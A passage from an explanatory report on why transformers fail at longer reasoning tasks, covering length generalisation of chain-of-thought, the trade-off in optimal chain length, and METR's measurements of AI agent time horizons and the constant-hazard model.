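Written steps let a transformer solve problems outside TC0, but perhaps only at lengths similar to those it trained on. The theorem covers standard ways of encoding positions. It doesn't give the length at which a real model will fail, and ordinary training differs from the idealised version the theorem assumes.

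Failures on longer tasks come from two operations that a long reasoning chain needs repeatedly: copying arbitrary text and finding the latest record of something. Suppose a chain records a variable's value each time a program sets it. To find the current value, the model has to pick out the last of many similar records. Transformers often learn to do this only for the distances they have seen in training.

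Kraus and colleagues propose a remedy for each:

- **Signposts.** A unique token next to each item serves as its address, so the model can find the item by matching the address instead of counting positions.
- **Value changes.** The chain records both the old and the new value, and only when the value changes. If a variable has gone 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1, it has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it must now be 1. The model can find this by counting, without knowing which record came last.

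They prove that, with both remedies and an unlimited supply of signposts, a chain can imitate any Turing machine in a way that carries over to longer inputs. The chain's length stays proportional to the machine's running time plus the length of the input. A real model's vocabulary is limited, but so is its context, and they estimate that half as many signposts as context tokens are enough. For a window of 256,000 tokens, that means 128,000 signposts, more than the vocabulary of 100,000 tokens assumed earlier.

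The remedies were tested on small transformers trained on sequences of up to 30 items. On parity, an ordinary chain of thought failed on longer strings, while one that recorded changes worked up to length 60. For the five shuffled cards, the method worked up to about 1.7 times the training length with signposts alone, and adding value changes improved it further. These figures come from the best three training runs for each format, so typical runs may do worse.

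Three existing language models, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also generally did better on the cards and on logical formulas when the worked examples used numbers as signposts, especially on longer problems. They read code more accurately when comments gave each variable's old and new value, even though they had to answer immediately.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about ordinary gradient descent on permutation tracking. Kraus and colleagues note that this proof also relies on a growing number of step identifiers.

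In an accuracy curve, this failure can look like an exhausted token budget, since accuracy may drop soon after the longest training length. Raising the token limit won't change where the drop occurs, but longer training examples or a better format may.

### The best length for a chain

If every written step can go wrong, a longer chain of reasoning not only uses more tokens but also gives errors more chances to accumulate. But using fewer steps makes each one harder. *When More is Less* (Wu et al.) explains the best chain length as a trade-off between these two effects.

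As a simple example, suppose a problem takes 60 operations, and a step that does m of them fails with probability e + c·m². The fixed risk e applies to every step, and c sets how fast the model's risk grows with the size of the step. The chance of failure is lowest with about 60·√(c/e) steps. The table uses an e of 0.4% for both models, and a c of 0.1% for the weaker model and 0.025% for the stronger one.

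| Steps | Operations per step | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 45% | 82% |
| 10 | 6 | 66% | 88% |
| 15 | 4 | 74% | 89% |
| 30 | 2 | 79% | 86% |
| 60 | 1 | 74% | 77% |

The weaker model does best with 30 steps and the stronger one with 15. The square in the formula is an assumption, and a different assumption would change the best number of steps. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) makes the same objection to the model by Wu and colleagues, but also predicts that more capable models do best with shorter chains. It cites their finding that larger models made the fewest errors after fine-tuning on shorter reasoning traces.

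Comparisons between chains for the same question support the same conclusion, but more weakly, because a model that has made a mistake may write more. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, choosing the longest chain lowered accuracy by 5 to 19 points compared with choosing one at random.

Expressivity results give only the minimum number of steps a chain needs to solve a problem. The best length is at or above that minimum and depends on error rates, which no theorem provides. As models improve, forecasters can expect chains to get shorter for problems of a given size, but larger problems will still take more tokens.

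### Time horizons of agents

The best-known measurements of failure on longer tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times and fits a logistic curve to find the horizon, as in the tests without written reasoning. But these agents have tools and may write up to their token limit.

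Time horizons have grown quickly. In January, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record, at about five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls predicting that month that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66.

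METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year.

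The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis handles human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks at the time couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks.

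It also added tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that METR's data might follow the slip formula, with minutes of human work in place of steps. In this constant-hazard model, an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute's worth of a task. With a 50% horizon of h, its success rate on a task of length t is

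2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon, h, then works like a half-life and determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is about a third of h, and the 99% horizon is about h/69. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed 80% of the time on 13-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 35 minutes. METR's logistic curve has a separate parameter for steepness, so it doesn't fix these ratios. Testing the 99% prediction directly would take many more short tasks, as METR explains.

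The constant-hazard model may describe the average over many tasks, but it doesn't fit individual tasks well. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In six attempts at each task of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the risk per minute were the same for every task, the six attempts would all succeed or all fail on fewer than 7% of these tasks, rather than about two thirds. Most of the failures therefore come from differences between tasks, such as whether a task needs a skill the model lacks, and not from slips that could happen on any task.

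Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from a constant hazard rate in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, whereas under a constant hazard rate AI would fail the longer ones far more often. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

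### Why the trend doesn't follow from expressivity

Expressivity theorems concern how the number of computational steps grows, and human working time measures that number as poorly for agents as for models that answer at once. METR excludes tasks that people could trivially split up, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. This makes its measure somewhat closer to span than to total work, but a long task can still have few dependent steps.

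The theorems also can't explain why horizons have grown from seconds to days. The result that a transformer writing polynomially many steps can solve the problems in P applies as much to the early models in METR's data as to the latest ones. If slips were the only cause of failure, the error rate per minute of human work would have to halve every few months to sustain the current trend. Whether it does depends on training data, reinforcement learning, tools and the ability to notice mistakes, none of which appear in the theorems.
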